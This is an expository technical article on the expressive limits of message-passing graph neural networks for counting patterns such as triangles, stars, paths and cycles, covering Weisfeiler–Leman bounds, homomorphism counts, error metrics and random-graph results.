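# Why message-passing neural networks can fail at counting patterns in graphs, and what dense graphs and large counts add to the problem

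## How a message-passing network computes, and what it means to count a pattern

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Graphs can represent molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, as well as friendships, bank transfers and interactions between proteins. Many questions about a graph depend on how often a small arrangement of nodes, or pattern, occurs in it. Certain groups of atoms indicate how a molecule behaves, for example, and *BEACON* (Najafi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for counting methods, notes that certain patterns of transactions can indicate money laundering. Exact algorithms can count patterns, but the computation they need grows steeply as patterns get larger and graphs get denser, so researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the counts. The standard neural network for graphs, the message-passing neural network (MPNN),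 has a provable weakness at counting patterns, though in practice its errors range from negligible to enormous.

The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there. Five patterns come up again and again. A triangle is three nodes with all three edges between them. A star is a centre with edges to several leaves and no others, so a 3-star has three leaves. A path is a chain of nodes, a cycle is a chain that closes on itself, and a clique is a group in which every pair has an edge. (A triangle is therefore both the smallest cycle and a small clique.)

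"Density" has two meanings in this literature, and they can rank the same two graphs in opposite orders. In graph theory it usually means the share of possible edges that are present, which is 2m/(n(n−1)) for n nodes and m edges and runs from 0 to 1. Najafi and colleagues instead use edges per node, m/n, which is half the average degree. One of their examples is a search for social networks with a density above 3, which would be impossible if density were a share. A network of 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges has five edges per node but only about 1% of its possible edges, while a clique of five nodes has only two edges per node but all of its possible edges. Neither measure shows how unevenly the edges are distributed, so half of the benchmark's sets of smaller graphs cap the maximum degree at 100 and the other half set no limit.

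### Message, update, readout

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, coined the name MPNN after noticing that at least eight existing models followed one template. Every node v starts with a state, a vector that holds its features, for example the type of atom. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same state. Then the network runs through T layers. In each layer it computes a message for every node and uses that message to update the node's state:

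$$m_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,\,h_u,\,e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,\,m_v)$$

Here h is a state, N(v) is the set of neighbours of v, and e holds any features of the edge, such as the type of bond. After the last layer a readout function R turns the collection of all node states into one prediction:

$$\hat{y}=R(\{h_1,\dots,h_n\})$$

Training adjusts M, U and R. All nodes in a layer use the same M and U, which may differ between layers. R must produce the same output for any ordering of the nodes, since their numbering is arbitrary. Information travels one edge per layer, so after T layers a node's state depends only on the part of the graph within T edges of it.

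An MPNN with one layer can count the 3-stars in a graph exactly. Every node starts with state 1, and each message is the neighbour's state, so the sum of the messages at a node is its degree d. The update then computes d(d−1)(d−2)/6, the number of ways to choose three neighbours out of d, and the readout adds these values over all nodes to give the number of 3-stars.

That only works because the messages add up. Many networks combine them in some other way, and the choice of aggregation decides what survives. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, worked this out by treating the neighbours' states as a multiset, a collection in which the same item may occur more than once. Suppose the neighbours can be in state a or state b:

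| Aggregation | What it keeps | {a, b} against {a, a, b, b} | {a, b} against {a, b, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | how many neighbours are in each state | different | different |
| Mean | the proportions of the states | same | different |
| Maximum | which states occur at all | same | same |

So the sum keeps the number of neighbours, which the mean loses. But a plain sum can give the same total for different neighbour states: 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 both make 4. To tell these apart, the network has to recode the states before adding them. If no node has more than nine neighbours, it could turn states 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 10 and 100, and the two sums become 101 and 20. Xu and colleagues proved that a suitable recoding always exists when the states come from a countable set and the number of neighbours has an upper limit. Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) adds a node's state, with an adjustable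 weight, to the sum of its neighbours' states and feeds the result through a small multi-layer network, which can learn the recoding.

They also showed how much accuracy networks lose when they cannot recover the number of neighbours. On two collections of graphs from Reddit, they gave every node the same features, so the networks could use only the graphs' structure. GIN classified 92.4% of the graphs correctly where there were two classes and 57.5% where there were five. Networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% and 20.0%, which is chance. The average of identical states is that same state, however many neighbours there are, so these networks computed the same vector at every node of every graph. Supplying the degrees as features raised their scores to 71.2% and 41.3%, still well short of GIN. The task was classification, but a network that cannot recover the degree cannot count 3-stars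 either. When node features are rich and rarely repeat, however, the mean separates neighbourhoods as well as the sum does.

Several well-known architectures fit the template with other weightings, and *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) describes three. One version of GraphSAGE takes the mean of the neighbours' states. The graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each neighbour's state by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, then adds the results. The graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for each neighbour from the two nodes' states, and the weights at a node sum to one. When the neighbours' states are identical, these weights are equal, so GAT also takes a mean.

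### Two triangles and a ring

Suppose the functions M, U and R are as good as they can possibly be. There is still a ceiling, and it comes from a much older algorithm. Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test or 1-WL, is a quick check on whether two graphs could be the same graph with the nodes renumbered. It goes like this:

1. Colour each node according to its features. Without features, every node gets the same colour.
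2. For each node, write down its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Give two nodes the same new colour only if both entries match.
3. Compare the graphs. If some colour occurs more often in one than in the other, the graphs differ. Otherwise return to step 2, until a round no longer splits any colour.

If the process stops without finding a difference, the verdict is only "possibly the same".

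The check often distinguishes two graphs after one round, as it does for a path of four nodes and a 3-star. All eight nodes start out white. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three. After one round the two graphs therefore have different colours, which shows that they are different graphs.

The test cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2. All twelve nodes start out white. In the first round, every node has the entry "white, with two white neighbours", so they all turn grey. In the second round, every entry is "grey, with two grey neighbours", so all twelve nodes again get the same new colour. The same happens in every later round, so the test returns "possibly the same", even though one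 graph contains two triangles and the other contains none.

An MPNN fails on this pair for the same reason, and the proof is by induction on the layers. All twelve nodes start in the same state because their features are identical. If all twelve share a state s after t layers, then each node has exactly two neighbours in state s, so its message is M(s, s) + M(s, s), and its new state is U applied to s and that message. This calculation is the same for every node in both graphs, so all twelve nodes again share one state. At the end, the readout receives six copies of the same vector from each graph, so it must return the same number for both, regardless of the number of layers, the width of the vectors or the length of training.

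Xu and colleagues proved in general that if an MPNN gives two graphs different outputs, colour refinement also distinguishes them. The converse holds for networks with enough layers if their aggregation, update and readout always map different inputs to different outputs. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, extended the first result to graphs with edge features, also by induction on layers.

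The problem with the two disconnected triangles also arises in real molecules. Sato gives the example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, both C₂₀H₂₀. Every carbon atom in each has three carbon neighbours, so an MPNN that starts from atom types cannot tell the molecules apart, although dodecahedrane has twelve rings of five carbons and decaprismane has none. The degrees need not all be equal. Such an MPNN also cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl (both C₁₀H₁₈), in which some carbons have two carbon neighbours and others have three. The argument does require matching features, because if one triangle's nodes carried a label that no node in the ring had, the first step of the induction would fail. How often such pairs occur in real data is an empirical question.

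### Three kinds of count

The number of copies of a pattern in a graph can be defined in at least three ways. As an example, the graph could be a triangle with nodes A, B and C, plus a fourth node D attached to C, and the pattern could be a path of three nodes.

| Kind of count | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph count | the chosen nodes may have extra edges among them | 5 |
| Induced subgraph count | the chosen nodes have no extra edges | 2 |
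| Homomorphism count | maps that send edges to edges; two pattern nodes may land on the same node | 18 |

The five subgraph copies are the three pairs of sides of the triangle, plus A–C–D and B–C–D. Only the last two are induced, because in the other three an edge joins the ends of the path. The eighteen homomorphisms are the two-step walks, including those that turn back, such as A–C–A.

The three counts can be computed from one another. Of the 18 homomorphisms, eight are walks that turn back, two for each of the four edges. The other ten cover each copy of the path twice, once in each direction, so the subgraph count is (18 − 8)/2 = 5. Three of these copies lie in the triangle and are not induced, so the induced count is 5 − 3 = 2. More generally, for any pattern, each kind of count is a fixed weighted sum of counts of another kind, taken over a finite list of related patterns. Curticapean,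 Dell and Marx (2017) use this fact in *Homomorphisms Are a Good Basis for Counting Small Subgraphs*, building on work by László Lovász from the 1960s. The list contains every graph that results from merging nodes of the pattern that have no edge between them. In a clique, every two nodes are already joined, so no nodes can be merged and no edges added. The subgraph and induced counts of triangles are therefore equal, and the homomorphism count is six times as large.

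For tree-shaped patterns, homomorphisms are the easiest of the three to count by message passing. In the example, every node starts at 1 and in each round replaces its state with the sum of its neighbours' states. After one round A, B, C and D hold 2, 2, 3 and 1. After two rounds they hold 5, 5, 5 and 3, which add up to 18, the number of two-step walks. The procedure only has to track where each walk currently ends. To count true paths, the network would also have to record which nodes each walk has visited, so that it could exclude walks that revisit one. Curticapean and colleagues describe the same gap for ordinary algorithms. Counting walks of k steps takes polynomial time, whereas counting paths is hard once k is allowed to grow. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024) proposes measuring a neural network architecture's power by the set of patterns whose homomorphisms it can count, and derives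 the architecture's ability to count subgraphs from that set.

Two smaller differences in convention can make results from different papers look inconsistent. First, *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2025) counts maps without merging, while most other papers count copies, so one triangle counts as six. This factor is constant for each pattern and causes no problem if the reader knows about it. Second, some methods predict a local count, the number of copies that contain a given node, instead of one total for the graph. In the example, A, B and C each have a local triangle count of 1 and D has 0; summing these and dividing by three gives the total.

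### When a network is "able to count"

Most of the theory uses a definition from Chen and colleagues. It applies to a family of functions, such as all the functions that MPNNs can compute with some choice of weights. The family can count a pattern on a set of graphs if, for every two graphs in the set with different counts of the pattern, some function in the family gives them different outputs.

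On a finite set of graphs, this requirement is equivalent to being able to approximate the count as closely as one likes, even though the outputs need not be the counts and a different function may separate each pair. To approximate the count, we can choose one function for each pair of graphs that needs separating, run them all side by side, and pass the list of outputs to another neural network that maps each list to the right number. This construction gives MPNNs no extra power, because several MPNNs side by side are equivalent to one wider MPNN, and the additional network can become part of the readout.

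Under this definition, one pair of graphs is enough to prove that an architecture cannot count a pattern, if the graphs have different counts and the architecture cannot tell them apart. MPNNs without node features therefore cannot count triangles on any set that contains both the two triangles and the ring, but they may be able to count triangles on a set without such pairs. Chen and colleagues used pairs of this kind to show that MPNNs cannot count most small patterns on the set of all graphs.

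Passing concerns expressiveness, meaning what some choice of weights would compute. Chen and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover optimisation or generalisation, and that it deals with the worst case rather than the average one. Pellizzoni and colleagues show that representing a count can be very different from learning it. If colour refinement separates every pair in a set of graphs of bounded size, then for any function on that set, including a subgraph count, some MPNN computes it. But the network in the proof recognises each graph individually and stores the answer for it. Its size grows at least in proportion to the number of graphs, which can be exponential in the number of nodes, and nothing in its construction helps it count patterns in a graph it has not stored.

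Learning means that training on a sample of graphs yields weights that also work on new graphs of the same sort. Getting correct counts outside the training range is a stronger requirement. In the 3-star example, the update has to compute d(d−1)(d−2)/6. A network trained only on degrees up to 10 may fit those values closely with some other curve, and then be badly wrong at degree 200, where the correct value is 1,313,400.

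Najafi and colleagues build part of this distinction into their benchmark. In the zero-shot setting, they train a model on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. On the new dataset, they also fine-tune such models for up to a tenth of the usual training time, train new models equally briefly, and train models in full. They reasonably regard zero-shot as the setting that matters, because a fixed graph needs counting only once and anyone who has the true counts to train on has little need for an estimate. The cause cannot be identified from a zero-shot failure alone, because the new graphs may be denser, larger, or just from a different field.

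### Measuring the error

The experiments mostly use three measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true counts. The normalised squared error, which Chen and colleagues report, is the average squared difference divided by the variance of the true counts, so a model that always predicts the average count scores 1. The Q-error, common in database research, is the larger of estimate/truth and truth/estimate. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate that is twice or half the true count scores 2. The Q-error is undefined when the estimate or the true count is zero.

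Suppose a graph contains 1,000,000 copies of a pattern and a model estimates 900,000. Compare that with a graph that contains a single copy, for which the model estimates 10:

| Measure | Truth 1,000,000, estimate 900,000 | Truth 1, estimate 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 100,000 | 9 |
| Squared error | 10,000,000,000 | 81 |
| Q-error | 1.11 | 10 |

The first estimate is far worse than the second by absolute error but far better by Q-error. The mean absolute error over both graphs is 50,004.5, of which the second graph contributes 4.5. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore does very little to correct its estimate for the second graph, whatever its architecture can represent.

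The normalised squared error of the first estimate depends on how widely the true counts in the test set vary. If their standard deviation is 1,000,000, this graph's squared error is 0.01 times the variance. If their standard deviation is 50,000, the same estimate has a squared error of 4 times the variance, which is far worse than answering with the average.

Pellizzoni and colleagues use another version, which divides the absolute error by the true count, or by 1 where the true count is zero. This gives 0.1 for the first estimate and 9 for the second. It works when the true count is zero, but it can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. A model that answers 0 for a graph with a million copies gets an error of only 1, while the error for an overestimate has no upper limit.

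Any MPNN without node features must give the same answer for both graphs, the two triangles and the ring. The answer that minimises the squared error is 1, halfway between the true counts of 2 and 0. The normalised squared error is then 1, the score of a model that has learned nothing, although the mean absolute error is also only 1. The Q-error is 2 for the triangles and undefined for the ring.

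## Proofs of which patterns can and cannot be counted

The two triangles and the ring of six show that an MPNN cannot count triangles on every graph. Theorists have since worked out, for every pattern, whether an MPNN can count it. Their proofs start from a bound that Xu and colleagues proved, as did *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2019): no MPNN separates two graphs that colour refinement cannot.

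### A pair of graphs for every connected pattern

Chen and colleagues found a recipe that turns any connected pattern with three or more nodes into two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, although they contain different numbers of induced copies of it. If the pattern is not a clique, it goes like this:

1. Pick two nodes of the pattern, x and y, that have no edge between them. Draw two copies of the pattern, and call the nodes of the second copy x′, y′ and so on.
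2. For the first graph, add an edge inside each copy: x–y and x′–y′.
3. For the second graph, add the two edges crosswise instead: x–y′ and x′–y.

The first graph contains no induced copy of the pattern. Each half has the same number of nodes as the pattern but one edge too many. Any other set of that many nodes includes some from each half, and because no edge connects the halves, the set is disconnected, whereas the pattern is connected. The second graph contains at least two induced copies, because its new edges run between the halves and each half is still a copy of the pattern.

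Colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs. At the start, every node has the same colour as its twin in the other half, and the same colour in both graphs, because twins have the same features. Suppose this still holds after some number of rounds. Only x, y, x′ and y′ have different neighbours in the two graphs. Node x has y as a neighbour in the first graph and y′ in the second, but y and y′ have the same colour, so x has the same multiset of neighbouring colours in both graphs. The same argument applies to y, x′ and y′. The colours therefore still match after the next round and, by induction, after every round.

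If the pattern is a path of three nodes, x and y are its two ends. Joining them inside each copy gives two triangles, and joining them across the two copies gives a ring of six nodes. This familiar pair of graphs is therefore the smallest example the construction produces. The triangles contain no induced three-node paths, while the ring contains six.

Every two nodes in a clique share an edge, so Chen and colleagues adapt the construction. They start from two separate cliques, delete the edge x–y from one and x′–y′ from the other, and add the edges x–y′ and x′–y. This destroys both cliques and creates no new one, since the two ends of each added edge have no neighbour in common. For triangles, the result is again the ring of six nodes.

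The theorem also covers patterns with particular types of nodes and edges, such as a functional group in a molecule, because both halves of each graph carry the same features. Only a feature that differs between twins could invalidate the proof. Without one, an MPNN can compute induced counts for only two connected patterns, the single node and the single edge.

### Stars

Subgraph counts are easier in some cases, because extra edges among the chosen nodes do no harm. For stars with k leaves, where k is at least 2, the count depends only on the degrees:

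$$\text{number of stars}=\sum_{v}\binom{d_v}{k}$$

Here d_v is the degree of node v. Every copy of the star has exactly one centre, the only node in it with more than one edge. With v as the centre, each choice of k of its d_v neighbours gives exactly one copy, whether or not those neighbours have edges among themselves. The formula fails for k = 1 because the star is then a single edge and either end could be the centre, so the sum counts every edge twice. A one-layer MPNN can compute this sum the same way it counts 3-stars.

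Chen and colleagues extended this to stars with features. For example, if the pattern is a carbon atom bonded to two hydrogens and an oxygen, a carbon with h hydrogen neighbours and o oxygen neighbours is the centre of h(h−1)/2 · o copies. In general, a node's contribution to the count depends only on its own features and the multiset of its neighbours' and edges' features, and an MPNN with sum aggregation can represent any function of those.

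A star with two leaves is also a path of three nodes, so the positive and negative theorems both apply to it. An MPNN can compute its subgraph count, which is 6 in both the two triangles and the ring, but not its induced count. The induced count is the subgraph count minus three for every triangle, so it is 0 in the two triangles and 6 in the ring.

Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018) proved that if nodes and edges have no features, colour refinement determines the subgraph counts only of stars and pairs of disjoint edges, with or without added isolated nodes. The number of pairs of disjoint edges is the number of all pairs of edges minus the number of two-leaf stars.

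### Why trees mark the boundary

The reason the list is so short becomes clear from homomorphism counts. An MPNN can compute the homomorphism count of any tree. Choose one node of the tree F as its root, and let h_F(v) be the number of homomorphisms that put the root on node v of the graph. For a tree with a single node, h_F(v) is 1. For any larger tree,

$$h_F(v)=\prod_{c}\;\sum_{u\in N(v)} h_{F_c}(u)$$

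where c runs over the children of the root and F_c is the branch that starts at c. Each level of the tree takes one layer, and adding h_F(v) over all nodes gives the total. The product is correct because the branches may overlap, so the maps for one branch do not restrict the maps for another. In a pattern with a cycle, two branches would have to meet again at the same node, and the sums do not record where each branch ended.

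Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018) proved that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* shows that for every pattern that contains a cycle, there are two graphs that no MPNN can separate, even though the pattern has a different number of homomorphisms into each. MPNNs can therefore count a pattern's homomorphisms exactly when the pattern is a forest, meaning a graph in which every connected piece is a tree.

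The counterexamples behind such theorems mostly come from a construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), which turns one connected graph into two larger graphs that are very hard to tell apart. For a triangle, one of the two graphs is a pair of separate triangles and the other is a ring of six nodes. Seppelt (2026), in *Distinguishing Graphs by Counting Homomorphisms from Sparse Graphs*, uses the same construction to prove further limits of this kind. He shows that for many families of forests, such as those with a fixed maximum degree, the homomorphism counts of the whole family do not determine the count of any pattern outside it.

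A subgraph count is a weighted sum of the homomorphism counts of the pattern and of all graphs formed by merging its unconnected nodes, and none of the weights is zero. If all these graphs are forests, an MPNN can compute every term and hence the sum. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* proves the converse by showing that the terms an MPNN cannot compute cannot cancel each other out on every graph. An MPNN can therefore count copies of a pattern if and only if all these graphs are forests.

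Arvind and colleagues' result now has a short proof. A pattern with a cycle fails because its list includes the pattern itself. A tree containing a three-edge path a–b–c–d fails because merging a and d creates a triangle. The only trees without such a path are single nodes, single edges and stars. Merging leaves of a star gives a smaller star, so stars pass. Among patterns made of several pieces, three disjoint edges can merge into a triangle, and so can an edge and a two-leaf star. Two disjoint edges can merge only into a path or a single edge, so they pass.

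MPNNs therefore cannot count cycles of any length, and they can count paths only up to three nodes. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* shows that the same limits apply to local counts, where the network predicts how many copies of the pattern contain a given node.

### The path with three edges

The path with three edges shows most clearly what an MPNN misses. It has four nodes and is a tree, so an MPNN can count its homomorphisms but not its copies. To count the copies directly, pick the middle edge of the path, between nodes u and v. The path continues from u to one of its d_u − 1 other neighbours and from v to one of its d_v − 1 other neighbours, which gives (d_u − 1)(d_v − 1) combinations. A combination is a true path unless both ends are the same node, in which case that node forms a triangle with u and v. Each triangle causes three such false paths, one for each of its edges in the middle position.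 So if T is the number of triangles,

$$\text{number of three-edge paths}=\sum_{uv\in E}(d_u-1)(d_v-1)\;-\;3T$$

The ring and the two triangles each have six edges, and every node has degree 2, so the sum is 6 · 1 · 1 = 6 for both graphs. The ring has no triangles, so its count of four-node paths is 6. The other graph has two triangles, so its count is 6 − 3 · 2 = 0, as it must be because each component has only three nodes.

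A two-layer MPNN can compute the sum exactly. The first layer finds the degrees. In the second, each node v adds up (d_u − 1)(d_v − 1) over its neighbours u, and the readout halves the total because each edge contributes twice. The triangle term is the only part the network cannot compute.

The size of this error depends on the graph. A network that outputs only the sum is exact on any graph without triangles. On the two triangles, it outputs six when the true number of paths is zero. In a clique of n nodes, triangles are as common as they can be, but the sum is only (n − 2)/(n − 3) times the true count, an overestimate of about 1% for 100 nodes. The error is small in large cliques because the number of ways to extend an edge at both ends grows faster with n than the number of triangles.

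The formula also suggests giving every node its number of triangles as an input feature, so that the network can subtract the missing term. *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes this common fix, in which homomorphism counts of chosen patterns become node features. It also studies an architecture whose layers combine information along all homomorphisms of a pattern instead of along single edges, and proves that this is strictly more expressive than an ordinary network with homomorphism counts as initial features. Both approaches require somebody to choose the patterns beforehand, and either a separate algorithm or a layer that needs more computation to find them.

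### Colouring tuples of nodes

A more general way past the limit is the k-WL test, which colours every ordered k-tuple of nodes instead of single nodes. A tuple's first colour records which of its nodes are identical, which have an edge between them, and their features. In each round, its new colour depends on its old one and on the colours of all tuples that differ from it in one position. With this numbering, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, but 3-WL is stronger than both. The number of tuples grows quickly with k, and a graph with 1,000 nodes already has a billion triples.

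Chen and colleagues proved that k-WL can count every pattern with up to k nodes, in both the subgraph and the induced sense, before it has run a single round. The first colours already describe all edges within each tuple, so the number of tuples of each colour fixes the counts. They left open whether k-WL could also manage the induced counts of some larger patterns. Lanzinger and Barceló (2023), in *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, proved that it cannot: from three nodes upwards, the induced count of a pattern with k nodes needs exactly k-WL. (They use the "folklore" version of the test, in which the dimension is one lower.)

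The proof relies on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Trees with at least one edge have treewidth 1, cycles have treewidth 2, and a clique of k nodes has treewidth k − 1. The higher a pattern's treewidth, the larger the tuples needed to count its homomorphisms. An induced count is a weighted sum of homomorphism counts that always includes the clique on the same number of nodes, because excluding copies with extra edges means subtracting them, including those with every possible edge. For this reason, an MPNN cannot count even sets of three nodes with no edges between them. The ring of six contains two such sets, and the two triangles contain none.

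Counting subgraphs can require a much lower WL level than counting induced subgraphs. Neuen proved in 2023, for graphs without labels, that the required level depends on the highest treewidth among the graphs formed by merging the pattern's nodes, and Lanzinger and Barceló extended this to labelled graphs. By this rule, 3-WL can count cycles of up to seven nodes but not of eight, because it fails once a merged graph has treewidth 3. The smallest such graph is the four-clique, and a cycle can fold onto it only if a closed walk of the same length covers all six of its edges. Each node of the four-clique has three edges, but a closed walk must enter each node as often as it leaves, so it has to repeat two edges and needs at least eight steps. The induced count of seven-node cycles needs 7-WL.

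Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a method only has to distinguish graphs with different counts of a pattern to be able to count it. Lanzinger and Barceló also show that whenever k-WL can do this, a single function of its final colours gives the actual count for every graph. The positive results therefore don't depend on memorising a finite set of graphs, although they don't imply that training would find the function.

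Some architectures gain part of this power with less computation. The subgraph GNN that *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* analyses runs an ordinary MPNN once for each node of the graph, with that node marked. When node u is marked, the first layer can identify u's neighbours, and the second can count the edges among them, each of which forms a triangle with u. Such a network can count the homomorphisms of exactly those patterns that can be turned into forests by removing one node. It can count cycles of length up to seven in a whole graph, but it cannot determine how many cycles of length five or six pass through a particular node.

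### Limits on depth and width

Colour refinement and k-WL run until their colours stop changing, but real networks have a fixed and usually small number of layers. Chen and colleagues proved that T rounds of k-WL cannot count induced paths with (k + 1) · 2^T or more nodes. For example, four rounds of 3-WL cannot count induced paths with 64 or more nodes.

One graph in the pair consists of two rings of m nodes, and the other is a single ring of 2m nodes. The large ring contains 2m induced paths of m nodes, while the small rings contain none because the two ends of such a path would be neighbours. To tell the graphs apart, the test would have to follow a ring all the way around. However, k nodes leave a long stretch of the ring unoccupied, and one round can at best halve that stretch by placing a node in the middle. If each ring has at least (k + 1) · 2^T nodes, T rounds are too few.

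Lanzinger and Barceló's later theorem also covers all these paths, since k-WL cannot count induced paths of more than k nodes no matter how many rounds it runs. The depth result adds that, when k is at least 3, k-WL fails on the rings only because it runs too few rounds, since enough rounds separate them.

All the impossibility results so far fail if every node has a distinct identifier, because then twins no longer look alike. Identifiers also make it easy to count triangles. Suppose each of the n nodes starts with a vector of length n that has a 1 in the node's own position and 0 elsewhere. After one layer in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors, every node has a list of its neighbours. In the second layer, the message from u to v can be the number of entries that their lists share, which is the number of triangles that contain both. Adding these messages over all nodes gives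 six times the number of triangles. But each node has to hold n numbers, so a graph with a million nodes would need a million numbers per node.

Andreas Loukas studied the trade-off between a network's depth and its width, meaning the size of the nodes' states, in *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (2019). Under certain assumptions, including distinct features for all nodes, MPNNs of unlimited size can compute anything that a computer can. Chen and colleagues point out that MPNNs lose power when depth and width are limited. Loukas showed that for a range of graph problems, depth times width must grow with the number of nodes. Intuitively, over d layers, an edge carries at most d messages of w numbers in each direction. If those numbers have limited precision, only a limited amount of information can pass between parts of the graph connected by few edges. More layers can make up for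 smaller states, and vice versa, but no network of fixed size can solve these problems on graphs of every size. The bound describes only how the required size grows, so it does not give the number of nodes at which a particular network starts to fail.

### What averages can still count

The theorems about stars assume sum aggregation. Mean aggregation loses the number of neighbours, but *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin, 2026) shows that networks using it can still answer some counting questions, provided the graphs meet certain conditions. These are yes-or-no questions about numbers of labelled nodes, not about patterns. An example is whether the cube of the number of red nodes is at most the square of the number of green nodes times the number of blue ones. The networks average over each node's neighbours and also, in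 every layer, over the whole graph.

Averaging over the graph turns the number of red nodes, r, into the share r/n. To multiply this by the share of green nodes, g/n, the network keeps the value r/n at green nodes, sets it to zero elsewhere and averages again, which gives rg/n². In the example, every term is a product of three counts, so every term is divided by n³ and the comparison has the same result as with the original counts. A mean network can therefore make any comparison of this kind if all terms have the same degree and there is no constant.

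A mean network cannot tell whether a graph has at least two blue nodes, because without edges, one blue node out of two gives the same averages as two out of four. Marking one node with a label that no other node has solves this. In a graph with n nodes, the average of that label is 1/n, from which the network can recover the scale. For example, to compare r² with b, where r and b are the numbers of red and blue nodes, the network can compute r²/n² and b/n, but these have different denominators. It therefore sets b/n to zero at every node except the marked one and averages again, which gives b/n². With one marked node, mean networks can check any polynomial condition on the numbers of nodes with each label in the whole graph.

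Conditions on the neighbours of one node need more assumptions. Sälzer and colleagues require that this node is marked and has an edge to itself, and that all nodes have the same number of neighbours, d. The edge to itself makes the marked node one of its own neighbours, so the average of the mark over them is 1/d, from which the network can recover the degree. Equal degrees ensure that the mean divides by the same number at every node. The degrees can differ if the network may also use sum or maximum aggregation. For nested conditions, which concern neighbours that themselves satisfy a condition on their neighbours, the theorems also require a tree-like structure around the marked node.

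Marking the node of interest is easy in practice, but requiring equal degrees and a tree-like structure excludes most real networks. The outputs for different answers are also very close. In the red, green and blue example, a 1,000-node graph that violates the condition may produce an output of only 10⁻⁹, while one that satisfies it produces 0. Ordinary training would have trouble with such a small difference.

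The number of stars of a given size centred at a node is a polynomial in the node's degree d. For instance, a node is the centre of at least 100 three-leaf stars exactly when d(d−1)(d−2) is at least 600. The number of triangles at a node is not a function of its degree alone, because it also depends on which of its neighbours are adjacent to each other.

### How far the impossibility proofs reach

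The impossibility proofs concern only the worst case, and the pairs of graphs they rely on may be rare. Chen and colleagues note that colour refinement separates almost all pairs of different graphs. Real datasets may also meet conditions under which plain networks can count patterns.

Nor do the proofs establish how large the error is, or that it grows with density. Three pairs of graphs illustrate this. In each pair, all nodes start with the same features, and colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs:

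| Pair | Nodes | Share of possible edges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate triangles; 500 separate rings of six | 3,000 | 0.07% | 1,000; 0 |
| Two cliques of 50, each node joined to one in the other clique; two groups of 50, each node joined to all of the other group | 100 | 50.5% | 39,200; 0 |
| Two triangles, plus 94 nodes joined to each other and to everything else; the same with a ring of six | 100 | 99.8% | 160,836; 160,834 |

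Within each of the first two pairs, every node has the same degree, so the argument for the two triangles and the ring also applies. In the third pair, all six original nodes gain the same 94 neighbours, which does not help to separate them.

The same theorem applies to all three pairs, but the size of the error differs. An MPNN must give the same answer for both graphs of a pair, so it is wrong by at least 500 triangles on one graph of the first pair and by at least 19,600 on one graph of the second. For the third pair, by far the densest, the answer 160,835 is off by one triangle on each graph, an error of about six in a million.

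## Calculations for large and dense random graphs

Random graphs can be used to calculate how typical the failures in the impossibility proofs are. The standard model is the Erdős–Rényi graph G(n, p), which has n nodes and includes each of the n(n−1)/2 possible edges independently with probability p. On average, p is the share of possible edges that are present. With p = 1/2, all graphs on n numbered nodes are equally likely, so any property that holds with probability close to 1 holds for almost all of them.

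Theorems about these graphs seem to conflict. Colour refinement separates almost all of them, which suggests that MPNNs can count any pattern in them. Yet many MPNNs give nearly the same output for every large random graph.

### Almost every graph has a fingerprint

Babai, Erdős and Selkow (1980), in *Random Graph Isomorphism*, showed that a very simple procedure gives each node of almost every graph a name of its own:

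1. Sort the nodes by degree and take the r nodes with the largest degrees, where r is 3 log₂ n rounded down (29 for 1,000 nodes). Give up if two of these degrees are equal.
2. Give every other node a code of r binary digits that record which of the r nodes are its neighbours. Give up if two nodes have the same code.

Step 2 rarely fails. At p = 1/2, two given nodes share a code with probability about 1/n³, and there are only about n²/2 pairs of nodes. Step 1 is harder to prove because many nodes of a large graph have the same degree. But the largest degrees are further apart, and in almost all graphs the top n^0.15 are distinct. Babai and colleagues put the probability of failure below n^(−1/7) for large n. This bound falls slowly and is still 0.14 at a million nodes.

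Colour refinement carries out both steps in two rounds. After the first round, a node's colour is its degree. After the second, its colour also lists its neighbours' degrees, which identify the high-degree nodes among them. According to the survey *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010), Babai and Kučera proved that a third round makes the probability of failure exponentially small in n.

If every node ends up with its own colour, the colours determine the whole graph, because each colour lists the colours of the node's neighbours. An MPNN with enough layers can therefore give each such graph a different output. So by Chen and colleagues' definition, MPNNs can count every pattern on a set that includes almost all graphs.

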